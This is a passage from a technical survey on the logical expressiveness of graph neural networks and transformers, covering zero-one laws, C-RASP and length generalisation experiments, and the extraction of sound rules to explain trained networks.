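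Suppose each node is red or blue with equal probability, and each pair of nodes has an edge with probability 0.1. In a graph with 100 nodes, a node has about 10 neighbours, and the proportion of red ones typically differs from one half by about 16 percentage points. With 10,000 nodes, it has about 1,000 neighbours, and the typical difference is 1.6 points. In a large graph, a layer that averages the neighbours' vectors therefore gives nearly the same result at every node of the same colour. Averaging over all the nodes at the end gives nearly the same vector for every such graph.

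If the average number of neighbours stays fixed as the graph grows, individual nodes still have different surroundings, which a network can use to classify them. But the proportion of nodes with each kind of surroundings approaches a fixed value, so the output for the whole graph still converges. Ronald Fagin published a similar result for logic in 1976. If the probability of an edge is fixed, any FO statement about whole graphs is true of almost all large random graphs or of almost none.

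The theorem holds for all weights, so it applies however the network is trained, but it doesn't apply if the network ends with a sharp threshold. If each node is equally likely to be red or blue, about half of all random graphs have more red nodes than blue. A mean network can compute the proportion of red nodes minus the proportion of blue ones, which is typically about 0.1 above or below zero with 100 nodes and 0.01 with 10,000. Checking whether this difference is positive correctly determines whether there are more red nodes, whatever the graph's size. But if the network turns the difference into a probability with a fixed smooth function, the probabilities for almost all large graphs approach the same value. Adam-Day and colleagues note that their result no longer holds if the network can contain such thresholds or use sums.

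*Zero-One Laws of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proves that sum networks, under restrictions on their weights, also give the same yes-or-no answer on almost all large random graphs. This happens because the sums grow with the graph until they pass the point where the activation function levels off. In the paper's experiments, networks with random weights had converged to one answer by around 1,000 nodes, though sum networks needed slightly larger graphs.

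Adam-Day and colleagues also tested networks with random weights on random graphs of up to 10,000 nodes and on graphs of up to 90,000 nodes from a map of Alaska. The outputs converged in both cases, though more slowly on the map graphs. These experiments don't establish how large a graph has to be before a trained network's output stops varying.

This convergence and Wittig and colleagues' guarantee both arise because many large graphs are close to one another. A finite training set can cover graphs of every size only if many large graphs are close to the same training example. Large random graphs are an extreme case, since nearly all of them are close together.

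### Whether expressiveness is the wrong thing to study

Several researchers doubt that expressiveness deserves so much attention. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) objects that comparisons with WL do not establish which functions a GNN of practical size can compute. *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) cites several studies in which highly expressive networks were not consistently necessary or helpful on common benchmarks. Maskey and colleagues mention work by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues in which models that ignored the edges beat sophisticated GNNs on some tasks.

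As Wittig and colleagues point out, expressiveness is necessary for learning but not sufficient. The success of models that don't use edges is consistent with this, and suggests that the labels in those tasks hardly depend on the edges, so even a very weak network is expressive enough.

Much of the criticism still stands after this reply. Once a design can make the distinctions a task requires, more expressiveness is no reason to expect higher accuracy, and the cycle experiment suggests that it can reduce accuracy. The objection about network size is strongest against the constructions that match WL and weaker against those that match GML, because the GML networks do not grow with the graph.

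## The same method applied to transformers

Researchers have also matched transformers, the networks behind large language models, with logics. They have tested the resulting predictions more directly than they have for GNNs, by training a network on short strings and testing it on longer ones. A transformer that is correct on strings of every length computes a property of strings uniformly, in the same sense as a GNN that is correct on graphs of every size.

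A transformer keeps a vector for every position in a sequence. In each layer, a position scores the other positions by comparing vectors, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of their vectors. This step is called attention. Like a readout, attention gives every position information about the whole input in a single layer. But a readout gives every node the same sum, while attention gives each position its own average, which preserves proportions but not totals. Language models also use a mask, which lets each position attend only to earlier positions and usually itself.

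### Graph transformers

A pure graph transformer applies attention to the nodes of a graph and ignores the edges. A GPS-network combines attention over all nodes with message passing along the edges. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* finds a logic that matches the expressive power of each, assuming no positional encodings.

With real numbers, GPS-networks capture the same FO formulas as GML extended with "some node of the graph satisfies φ". Pure graph transformers match the part of this logic without quantifiers over neighbours. With floats, GPS-networks match GML with global counting exactly, even outside FO. This gives them the same power as float GNNs with a readout. The change from reals to floats removes some properties and adds others:

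| Property of the graph | GPS-network, reals | GPS-network, floats |
|---|---|---|
| some node is green | yes | yes |
| at least two nodes are green | no | yes |
| at least half the nodes are green | yes | no |

Real numbers don't help with the second property. Every average is the same in a graph of one green node as in a graph of two green nodes and no edges, so all the nodes get the same vectors. The third property needs only a proportion, which attention with equal weights computes directly. For the first property, the construction needs a step function, as with mean networks, because the proportion of green nodes can be arbitrarily small.

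Floats make absolute counting possible through underflow, the rounding of very small numbers to zero. Suppose attention spreads its weight equally over the m green nodes, and each has the value f, the smallest positive float. In exact arithmetic the average is f for every m. In floating-point arithmetic, each term f/m rounds to 0 when m is at least 2, so the result is 0 exactly when there is more than one green node. If each node has the value 4f instead, the result becomes 0 once there are eight green nodes.

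The paper reports no experiments. The tests of this approach come from transformers that read strings.

### A logic that can only look back

For strings, the counterpart of a node classifier is a language, which is the set of strings a network should accept. The first logical results gave bounds rather than exact matches. In 2023, David Chiang and colleagues found a version of first-order logic with counting that can express everything fixed-precision transformer encoders can compute. They also showed that encoders using real numbers can compute everything this logic expresses. In the same year, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that first-order logic with majority quantifiers ("for more than half of the positions") can express everything computed by transformers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length.

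Li and Cotterell (2025) give an exact match in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*. Their transformers round all numbers to a fixed precision, have no positional encodings, and let each position attend only to strictly earlier ones. The matching logic is a fragment of temporal logic with three kinds of formula:

- A letter, such as b, is true at the positions that contain it.
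- ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ have their usual meanings.
- Pφ is true at a position if φ is true at some earlier position.

To decide whether a string belongs to the language, we evaluate the formula at an extra position just after the last letter. For example, the formula P(b ∧ ¬P(a ∨ b)) defines the strings of a's and b's that begin with b. It is true for baa, because no letter comes before the b, and false for abb, because each b has a letter before it.

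No formula defines the strings that end with b. To prove this, we describe each position to depth 0 by its letter, and to depth d + 1 by its letter and the set of depth-d descriptions that occur earlier. A formula that nests P at most d deep can use only the descriptions to depth d. As we read the endless string ababab… one letter at a time, the set of these descriptions that have occurred can only grow. There are finitely many possible descriptions to depth d, so the set eventually stops changing. From then on, the formula has the same truth value after every letter, but the string read so far ends with b only after every second letter.

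The same argument shows that the logic cannot define (ab)\*, the strings that repeat ab any number of times. Applying it to bbb… shows that the logic also cannot define PARITY, the strings with an even number of b's.

Even Pφ is difficult to compute with fixed precision. If attention spreads its weight evenly over too many positions, each weight rounds to 0 and the network misses them all. Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer. In the example below, the weights vanish as soon as there is more than one position to attend to:

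| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ is true | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First layer finds an earlier φ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| φ is true and the first layer found an earlier one | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer finds an earlier position of that kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either layer succeeded | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first layer fails at positions 4 and 5. But it can succeed only while few positions satisfy φ, so the third row never contains too many 1s for the second layer to handle. The last row is correct at every position.

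### Training up to length 40, testing up to 500

Li and Cotterell trained five-layer transformers on strings of up to 40 letters and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They made 15 training runs per language, with five random seeds and three learning rates. These are the accuracies for eight of their twelve languages, in per cent:

| Language | Definable | Best run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
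| begins with b | yes | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| contains an a | yes | 100.0 | 88.8 |
| contains an a and, somewhere later, a b | yes | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| ends with b | no | 64.8 | 57.3 |
| contains a followed directly by b (more than two letters in the alphabet) | no | 62.1 | 57.9 |
| (ab)\* | no | 87.7 | 71.5 |
| even number of b's | no | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| some number of a's, then equally many b's | no | 83.3 | 53.6 |

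The best run reached 100% on all five definable languages and on none of the seven undefinable ones. An LSTM, an older design that reads a string one letter at a time, reached 100% on all twelve, so the training data was sufficient.

The predictions were right, but rounding cannot explain the failures. Li and Cotterell note that they used single precision and that no test string was long enough for the attention weights to vanish. The theorem guarantees failure only on much longer strings. At the lengths they tested, a theory that allows exact counting describes the arithmetic better, as it does for single-precision GNNs.

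The failure on "ends with b" also depends on the design. The network produces its output at a separate end marker and has no information about positions. If it produced the output at the last letter, the answer would depend only on that letter.

### A logic that can count

C-RASP, short for "counting RASP", is a small programming language that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024. It is equivalent to a temporal logic in which #[φ] stands for the number of positions so far, including the current one, where φ is true. Formulas can add such counts and compare the results, much like the Presburger quantifiers that match some GNNs. The formula for balanced brackets has two parts:

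#[ ( ] = #[ ) ] ∧ #[ #[ ( ] < #[ ) ] ] = 0

The first part requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The string "())(" passes the first test, with two of each, but fails the second because its first three symbols contain one opening bracket and two closing ones.

C-RASP can also define (ab)\*, by requiring equal numbers of a's and b's at the end and, at every earlier point, either equal numbers or exactly one more a than b. It cannot define PARITY. On the string bbb…, every basic count is either 0 or the number of letters so far, so a comparison between sums of counts eventually stays true or stays false. A count of the positions where that comparison holds then eventually stops growing or grows by 1 with each letter, and the same reasoning applies to the next level of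 nesting. The truth value of every formula therefore eventually stops changing, whereas the value of PARITY changes with each letter.

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) prove in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* that C-RASP exactly matches transformers that round all numbers except the sums inside attention. Li and Cotterell's transformers round those sums too, so they cannot count. The match with C-RASP also preserves depth, so formulas that nest # at most k deep correspond to transformers with k layers. As in the GNN construction for GML, the width depends on the number of subformulas. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), a width of twice that number plus a constant is enough.

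### Predicting the number of layers

The match with depth gives a testable prediction. Let Lₖ be the set of strings made of k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a's, so that L₃ includes aabbba. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang prove that recognising Lₖ takes k layers for k ≥ 3.

In the proof, a string is a path in the plane, with one step right for each a and one step up for each b. A comparison of counts with no other comparisons nested inside it corresponds to a straight line, and is true on one side and false on the other. A large enough area always contains a large rectangle that none of the lines cross. If the middle of the string stays inside this rectangle, the innermost comparisons don't change there, so we can remove them and reduce the depth by one. Repeating this leaves a formula of depth 1, which depends only on how many a's and b's the middle contains, not on their order.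 It can't distinguish a middle of b…ba…a from one of a…ab…b, although the two give the whole string different numbers of blocks.

In the experiments, the network had to predict at each position which symbols could come next. This is slightly easier than recognition because all the strings come from the language. For this task, the theory predicts that k layers can handle at most k + 2 blocks. The training strings had 201 to 250 letters, and the test strings had up to 400. An answer counted as correct only if the prediction was right at every position.

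| Blocks | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers needed, in theory | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Accuracy with one layer fewer (%) | 22 | 51 | 37 | 49 | 75 | 66 | 77 | 31 | 27 |
| Accuracy with that many layers (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 96 | 96 | 62 |

Accuracy rises sharply at the predicted number of layers in every column. The scores of 75% and 77% with one layer fewer don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that such a network fails on some strings. With twelve blocks, suitable weights exist for a ten-layer network, but training produced a network that was right only 62% of the time.

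### Predicting which languages generalise

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) connects C-RASP to training through an idealised learner. For each n, the learner takes all transformers with room for n letters that are right on every string of up to n/2 letters, and picks one that is nearly the simplest. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers, the precision and the size of the weights. If a C-RASP program defines the language, then from some n onwards the chosen transformer is right on all strings of up to n letters. This is because the preference for simplicity leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from, and each wrong one is ruled out once n/2 reaches the length of a string it gets wrong.

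The programs may use some information about positions, such as which letter comes immediately before the current one or whether the position is odd or even. With this information they can define "a followed directly by b", but they cannot define PARITY or copy arbitrary strings. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of bits the first N letters can pass to later positions is only proportional to log N, whereas copying N arbitrary letters takes about N bits.

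Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 150. Of 17 regular languages (those that a machine with finitely many states can recognise), they found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on only those 13. They could also copy strings without repeated symbols, a task for which a program exists, but had difficulty copying strings with repetitions. All of these problems lie in TC0, so membership in that class predicts none of the failures. However, the researchers chose the network sizes and training settings partly by performance on strings of up to 100 letters, so only the results on strings of 101 to 150 letters are a fair test.

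Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, give an algorithm that decides whether C-RASP can define a given regular language. They also ran a larger test, training transformers without positional encodings on 125 languages, again with strings of up to 50 letters, and testing them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for the languages in C-RASP and soon collapsed for the others.

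Two example languages look almost the same. One repeats the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and the other repeats ab and aabb, but C-RASP can define only the first. In both, a network has to detect whether it is in the middle of a long block. In the first language, it can count the b's that bring the total of b's to two more than the total of a's, and subtract the a's that make the totals equal again. Both events occur only in bbaa, so the difference is 1 in the second half of that block and 0 elsewhere. In the second language, the b that makes the totals equal again ends both kinds of block, so the subtraction would also include the short blocks. Earlier theories did not explain why transformers generalise on only one of these languages.

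The reported curves show the best of several successful training runs, and the network size was chosen using the longest test strings. The successes therefore show that training can find a network that generalises, but not that it usually does. The failures are stronger evidence, because the same search found no network that generalised.

The theories conflict on (ab)\*, which C-RASP can define but Li and Cotterell's transformers failed to learn. Differences in training may explain the conflict. Yang, Veseli and colleagues' networks had to predict a machine's state after every letter, which provides much more feedback than a single yes or no per string. Li and Cotterell also made (ab)\* hard by using negative examples that differ from a correct string in one letter, which changes an average by only 0.002 at length 500.

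### When a formula exists but is too long

Transformers don't generalise on the language of strings that have an even number of b's and at most 50 of them, although C-RASP can define it by listing the cases #[b] = 0, #[b] = 2 and so on up to 50. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains the failure by the size of the formula. It proves, for two fragments of C-RASP, that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the size of the shortest formula. The list of cases grows in proportion to the limit on b's, so the bound is exponential in that limit. Transformers generalise almost perfectly on "more than 50 b's", which needs only the short formula #[b] > 50. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the first language needs that many training strings.

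No such bound exists for C-RASP as a whole. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that, even with two layers, no algorithm can compute how long the training strings must be to ensure generalisation. Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees success from some length onwards, but in general nobody can calculate that length.

Two logics can define the same languages but suggest different numbers of transformer layers. The logic with only P has to nest P 1,000 deep to require that a string contain 1,000 a's, which suggests a transformer with 1,000 layers. Zetzsche and colleagues note that a fragment of C-RASP with the same expressive power needs only one comparison, which suggests one layer. They also note that one layer is enough in experiments.

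### Small models and written reasoning

These experiments all trained small transformers from scratch on artificial languages. Li and Cotterell's transformers had five layers and vectors of 64 numbers, and the largest that Yang, Veseli and colleagues tried had twelve layers and vectors of 256 numbers. Large language models are far bigger, learn from ordinary text first, and usually have positional encodings. Some impossibility results depend on these details. For example, *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites a construction in which a transformer with a fixed number of layers computes PARITY, using positional encodings that grow quickly with the position.

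Language models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is known as chain of thought. Each new symbol becomes part of the input for the next step. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) adds this to C-RASP by giving each possible output symbol a formula that determines when to write it. Such a program can compute PARITY:

1. While there are fewer written symbols than b's in the input, write "odd" if the current symbol is not "odd", and "even" if it is.
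2. When the two numbers are equal, reject if the current symbol is "odd", and accept otherwise.

For an input with three b's, the program writes "odd, even, odd" and rejects. At each step, it only compares two counts and checks the latest symbol. The inexpressibility theorem for PARITY thus applies to a transformer that must answer immediately, but not to one that may first write one symbol for each b.

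*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) finds that C-RASP with written steps still cannot carry out every computation, however long the reasoning. For example, without positional information it cannot check whether the second half of a string repeats the first. The later computation depends on the first half only through a fixed number of counts, each no larger than the length of that half, so long strings have far more possible first halves than combinations of counts. Two different first halves u and v must therefore produce the same counts, and the program gives the same answer on uu and vu, although only uu is a repetition. Information about the distance between positions removes this obstacle by letting a later step look up one particular earlier letter. With relative positions and written steps, C-RASP programs can simulate any computer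 program.

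## Explaining a trained network with logical rules

Suppose a social network's GNN recommends a person exactly when that person has a friend who is a musician. A single logical formula stating this condition would describe the GNN's answers on every graph. Nunn and Schwarzentruber (2023) give this example in *A Modal Logic for Explaining some Graph Neural Networks* and regard an algorithm that finds such a formula for any given GNN as the ultimate goal of explanation.

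If a class of networks matches a logic exactly, every network in the class has a formula like this. Nunn and Schwarzentruber give a fast way to compute one for local networks that use sums and the truncated ReLU. If the weights are whole numbers, every vector entry is always 0 or 1, so a formula can stand for each entry. Let φ₁, …, φ_d be the formulas for the entries before a layer. The formula for a new entry is then

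c₁[φ₁] + … + c_d[φ_d] + a₁#φ₁ + … + a_d#φ_d + b ≥ 1.

Here [φ] is 1 if φ is true at x and 0 otherwise, #φ is the number of x's neighbours that satisfy φ, and the coefficients are the layer's weights. Repeating this for every layer gives a formula for the whole network.

The formula is exact, but it restates the network's arithmetic in a different notation, so someone who can't understand the weights will not understand the formula either. Much of the research on explanation therefore looks for short rules that each account for some of a network's predictions.

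### Sound and complete rules

Many of these rules come from work on knowledge graphs, which store facts such as "Ann advises Bob" as labelled edges and "Ann is a professor" as labels on nodes. Knowledge graphs usually have gaps, and a GNN can predict the missing facts. The rules are in Datalog, a simple rule language for databases:

advises(x, y) → Professor(x)

The part before the arrow is the body, and the part after it is the head. Wherever the body holds, the rule derives the head.

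A rule is *sound* for a network if, on every input graph, the network predicts every fact that the rule derives. A set of rules is *complete* if it derives every fact that the network predicts. A set of rules that is both sound and complete is equivalent to the network.

For example, suppose a network gives x the score a + ½c, where a is the number of people x advises and c is the number of courses x teaches. It predicts Professor(x) if the score is at least 1.

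- The rule above is sound, because anyone who advises somebody scores at least 1.
- teaches(x, y) → Professor(x) is not sound, because someone who teaches one course and advises nobody scores only ½.
- teaches(x, y) ∧ teaches(x, z) ∧ y ≠ z → Professor(x) is sound, because two courses are enough.

The first rule isn't complete, since the network also accepts people who teach two courses and advise nobody. The first and third rules together are complete, so they are equivalent to the network.

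Soundness concerns the network's predictions, so a sound rule can be false in the real world. The first rule is sound for this network even though some people who advise students are not professors. A sound rule explains a prediction because its body guarantees that prediction, whatever else is in the graph.

### Checking a rule on a few small graphs

The definition of soundness covers infinitely many graphs, but checking a few small ones is enough if the network has no negative weights and its activation function never decreases and never returns a negative number. Adding facts to the graph then cannot lower any number in the first layer, so it cannot lower any number in later layers either. Such a network is *monotonic*, which means that adding facts never removes a prediction.

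To check a rule, we build the smallest graphs in which its body holds and run the network on each. There can be several such graphs, because different variables may stand for the same node. If we drop the condition y ≠ z from the third rule, y and z can be the same course. The graph for that case has only one course, so the score is ½ and the rule fails. With the condition, there are three cases: x is the same node as y, the same node as z, or different from both. The rule holds in all three. Any graph in which the body holds contains a copy of one of these small graphs, and its other facts can only raise the score, so the rule is sound.

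A single negative weight can invalidate this check. Suppose the network subtracts 1 from the score of anyone labelled as a student. The rule about advising still passes the check on the small graphs, which contain no labels, but a student who advises one person scores 0.

*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Matthew Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) shows that the check can still work for some outputs of a network with some negative weights. A negative weight doesn't matter for an output's rules if it cannot influence that output. Two negative effects can also cancel. If adding facts can only lower one entry of a node's vector, and the output at that node subtracts this entry, the output can only rise.

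### The logic of monotonic networks

In *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, Wałęga and Cuenca Grau prove that monotonic local networks compute exactly the properties expressible in existential-positive GML, which has "and", "or" and "at least k neighbours", but not "not". If the networks aggregate with the maximum, k is always 1. In both cases a node may have several labels or none.

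The match is not restricted to properties that FO can define, so no monotonic network can compute "more red neighbours than blue". A monotonic network can still compare a weighted count with a threshold. Suppose it accepts x if r + 2b ≥ 4, where r and b are the numbers of red and blue neighbours. There are three minimal ways to reach 4, and they give the formula

(r ≥ 4) ∨ (r ≥ 2 ∧ b ≥ 1) ∨ (b ≥ 2).

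The output of a network with L layers at x depends only on the unravelling of x to depth L, which is a tree. An accepted tree is minimal if no smaller accepted tree fits inside it. Each minimal tree has a positive formula that describes it. The proof shows that there are always finitely many minimal trees, so joining their formulas with "or" gives a formula for the network.

With one layer and neighbours that are either red or blue, a tree is described by the colour of its root and a pair of counts (r, b). Any infinite list of such pairs contains one that is followed later by a pair at least as large in both numbers. The smaller tree then fits inside the larger one, so the trees on the list cannot all be minimal. In deeper trees, the children of the root are themselves roots of shallower trees, so a theorem by Graham Higman about sequences can extend the argument one level at a time. The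 argument only works if depth is limited. Otherwise, there are infinitely many trees that don't fit inside one another, such as paths of different lengths with a fork at each end.

Wałęga and Cuenca Grau also prove that every monotonic network has an equivalent one with no negative weights. Banning negative weights therefore rules out only properties that can become false when the graph grows, such as "exactly two red neighbours" and "no blue neighbours".

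### High accuracy without a single sound rule

The relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN), a GNN widely used for knowledge graphs, has separate weights for each kind of edge, and these weights can be negative. Morris and colleagues tested whether R-GCNs learn rules under favourable conditions. They took two standard knowledge graphs, WN18RR and FB15K-237, chose simple Datalog rules, and added the facts that follow from them. The "hierarchy" datasets, for example, use rules of the form R(x, y) → S(x, y). They then trained two-layer networks to predict missing facts, both as ordinary R-GCNs and with every negative weight set to zero after each training step, which makes the network monotonic.

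| Dataset | R-GCN: accuracy (%) | R-GCN: added rules that are sound (%) | Monotonic: accuracy (%) | Monotonic: added rules that are sound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN, hierarchy | 98.87 | 0 | 98.75 | 100 |
| WN, symmetry | 98.95 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| WN, hierarchy with many more added facts | 99.66 | 0 | 99.67 | 98 |
| FB, hierarchy | 92.21 | 0 | 97.47 | 54.05 |
| FB, symmetry | 94.03 | 0 | 98.11 | 91.4 |
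| FB, hierarchy with many more added facts | 98.87 | 0 | 99.67 | 51.9 |

Morris and colleagues proved that no Datalog rule, whether or not it was one of the added rules, was sound for these R-GCN networks, including the one with 99.66% accuracy.

The proof shows how to construct a counterexample to any rule by adding nodes to a graph. It starts with the smallest graph in which the body of the rule holds. Suppose the head is Professor(Ann). The proof connects Ann to a new node, and connects that node to d further new nodes, which raise some entries in the middle node's vector. If the last layer gives these entries a negative total weight, each of the d nodes lowers Ann's score by the same small amount, so with enough of them her score falls below the threshold. The original facts remain, so the rule still derives Professor(Ann), but the network no longer predicts it.

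The construction works for every rule body, so one such negative path excludes every rule with that head. Morris and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of labels and edge types per network and found such a path for every output of every R-GCN.

The graph that breaks a rule can be very unusual. If each extra node lowers the score by 0.01 and Ann's score was 5 above the threshold, breaking the rule takes about 500 extra nodes, all attached at the same place. A network can therefore follow a rule on every graph it is given in practice even though the rule is unsound. Morris and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is doubtful evidence that a model has learned the rules behind the data. Their result shows that none of these networks follows any such rule without exception, but it doesn't show how often exceptions occur on realistic graphs. They suggest studying weaker definitions of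 soundness.

The result also applies only to positive rules, because Datalog rules of this kind cannot contain "not". For example, no positive rule is sound for a network that accepts a node with more red neighbours than blue, because adding enough blue neighbours can always reverse the answer. Yet the condition r − b ≥ 1 describes this network exactly, and the GML formula "x has a red neighbour and no blue neighbours" guarantees acceptance. An R-GCN without a sound Datalog rule may likewise have an exact formula in a richer logic.

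### The price of sound rules

Monotonic networks did at least as well as R-GCNs on almost all of these datasets, but all the facts added to them came from positive rules. Morris and colleagues also built datasets where some rules have exceptions, of the form "if R(x, y), then T(x, y), unless S(y, z) for some z". A monotonic network cannot learn an exception, because adding the fact S(y, z) can never remove one of its predictions.

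For these datasets they also tried a compromise in which they set the smallest weights, positive or negative, to zero during training until a chosen share of the outputs were monotonic. The table shows the results for a mixture of hierarchy rules with and without exceptions, and for NELLv1, a standard benchmark with no added rules.

| Outputs that must be monotonic | Mixed rules: accuracy (%) | Mixed rules: added positive rules that are sound (%) | NELLv1: accuracy (%) |
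|---|---|---|---|
| none (R-GCN) | 89.0 | 0 | 60.4 |
| more than 0% | 79.5 | 0 | 61.2 |
| more than 25% | 71.1 | 8 | 67.4 |
| more than 50% | 69.6 | 30 | 71.5 |
| all (no negative weights) | 66.9 | 52 | 91.9 |

On the mixed dataset, accuracy fell with each gain in sound rules. Making only about 9% of the outputs monotonic lowered it by almost ten percentage points and made none of the added rules sound. On NELLv1, accuracy rose. Part of that rise may come from how Morris and colleagues chose the threshold for a positive prediction, because the benchmarks had few usable examples for setting it.

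A large number of sound rules isn't necessarily a good sign either. If a network predicts every possible fact, every rule is sound for it. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) describes a network that came close to this. The paper studies networks with a scoring function, which uses the final vectors of two nodes to determine whether to predict an edge between them. For a monotonic network on NELLv1 with the scoring function NAM, 970 of the 980 possible rules with a single condition were sound. The network found all the true facts in the test set, but only 52% of its positive predictions were correct.

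### Mean aggregation

The R-GCNs in the 2024 experiments added up the neighbours' vectors, but the original design can also take their mean. With the mean, removing negative weights does not make a network monotonic, because a new neighbour with small values lowers the mean. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, worked out which positive rules can still be sound.

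The rules can express very little about a node's neighbours. Suppose the rule "if x has at least three red neighbours, then A(x)" is sound for a mean network without negative weights. Suppose also that x has three red neighbours and m neighbours with no labels or edges of their own. The rule applies, so the score of x is at least the threshold t for every m. As m grows, the red neighbours' share of the average approaches zero. Because the layers are continuous, the score of x approaches the score it would have with just one of the unlabelled neighbours, so that score is also at least t. No other set of neighbours gives x a lower score, so the simpler rule "if x has any neighbour, then A(x)" is also sound.

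Morris and Horrocks prove that the same is true of every positive rule in the logic they consider, which has "and", "or" and "at least k neighbours". If such a rule is sound, it follows from sound rules whose conditions mention only x's own labels and the kinds of edges x has. The proof assumes that the network accepts scores equal to the threshold. The results are quite different if the score must exceed the threshold.

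These simple rules are easy to check. We give x the required labels, connect it to a single unlabelled node with each required kind of edge, and run the network once. The number of rules is also finite. In the WN datasets, a rule has one of 11 heads and any subset of 15 possible conditions, so there are 11 × 2¹⁵ = 360,448 rules. Morris and Horrocks checked all of them.

On the symmetry dataset, the mean networks reached 100% accuracy but had only 0.4 sound rules on average. The rules that generated the data have the form R(x, y) → R(y, x). With the encoding used in these experiments, a positive rule can be sound only if it follows from rules that keep x and y in the same order. In the networks that used sums and no negative weights, all of the symmetry rules had been sound.

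On FB237v1, a benchmark derived from FB15K-237, the networks had an average of 29 sound rules with an empty body. An empty body imposes no condition, so each of these rules makes the same prediction for every case given to the network. This problem was not visible in the networks' accuracy, which at 71.8% was slightly higher than the 68.7% of mean networks with unrestricted weights.

For example, one of the sound rules on LUBM, a dataset about universities, was "everything is a publication". The networks passed messages along incoming edges, which publications in LUBM don't have, so a publication received no information from other nodes. If a network without negative weights accepts a node with no labels and no messages, it must accept every node, because labels and messages can only raise the score. Banning negative weights makes the rules checkable, but it may also cause some of the absurd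 ones. Networks with negative weights could avoid this particular mistake.

For a single prediction, Morris and Horrocks can always construct a sound rule, even if no simple one applies. The rule describes the labels and edges within L steps of x, and it limits the number of neighbours so that extra ones cannot dilute the mean. On LUBM these rules had 25 conditions on average. Checking for a simple rule first reduced the average to 11, and a simple rule was enough for all but 22 of 1,990 correct positive predictions. They searched only for simple rules with at most four conditions, so some of the remaining rules must have been very long.

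Many of the simple rules are informative. One sensible rule is that every research assistant is a graduate student. Another is that anyone who advises somebody is an assistant professor, and a third is that anyone who advises somebody is an associate professor. A data engineer could see at once from the last two that something is wrong, without knowing anything about the network's weights.

### Rules that are usually right

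Approximate methods work with a network without restricting its weights. They fit rules to its outputs on a set of graphs and then measure *fidelity*, the proportion of test graphs on which the rules and the network give the same output.

Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LOGICXGNN*, explain networks that classify whole graphs, in three stages:

1. They describe each node by the shape of its surroundings and by whether certain entries of its final vector are above a threshold. A decision tree, which classifies by asking a sequence of yes-or-no questions, selects the entries and thresholds that best predict the network's answers.
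2. They record which of these descriptions occur in each graph. Another decision tree turns this record into rules such as "if description 3 occurs, the graph belongs to class 1".
3. They translate the descriptions into conditions on the input, such as "the graph has a node with exactly two neighbours".

The table compares the fidelity of these rules, in per cent, with that of two earlier methods. Fidelity here weights the classes equally, so rules that always give the same answer score 50% when there are two classes. Rules that contradict each other or give no answer count as wrong, so a method can score below 50%.

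| Dataset | LogicXGNN | GraphTrail | GLGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP (molecules) | 85.3 | 50.0 | no rules found |
| BAMultiShapes (artificial graphs) | 82.7 | 79.8 | 31.1 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 81.4 | 65.9 | 39.0 |
| IMDB-B (film collaborations) | 74.2 | 35.4 | 0.0 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 73.8 | 60.0 | 9.6 |
| Reddit | 87.4 | timed out | timed out |
| GitHub | 65.0 | timed out | timed out |
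| Twitch | 59.7 | timed out | timed out |

Even the best of these methods disagrees with the network on an eighth to two fifths of the cases. On Twitch, its rules do only slightly better than always giving the same answer.

Fidelity can also be misleading. Geng and colleagues point out that GraphTrail's reported fidelity on Mutagenicity is 66%, although none of the molecular fragments it presents as explanations is chemically valid. GraphTrail calculates fidelity with abstract concepts, then searches for a fragment to illustrate each one. Users see the fragments, so Geng and colleagues measure fidelity on those instead.

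LogicXGNN recovers the correct rule on the artificial graphs, where that rule is known. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains at least two of three shapes: a house, a wheel and a grid. With a decision tree of depth 10, the extracted rules cover all three pairs of shapes.

Another approach replaces the network with a logical model. In *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks*, Pluska, Welke and colleagues (2024) train decision trees to imitate a trained GNN, using tests written in an extension of C2. The trees are short and generally about as accurate as the GNN, but they are more accurate when C2 can express the correct answer.

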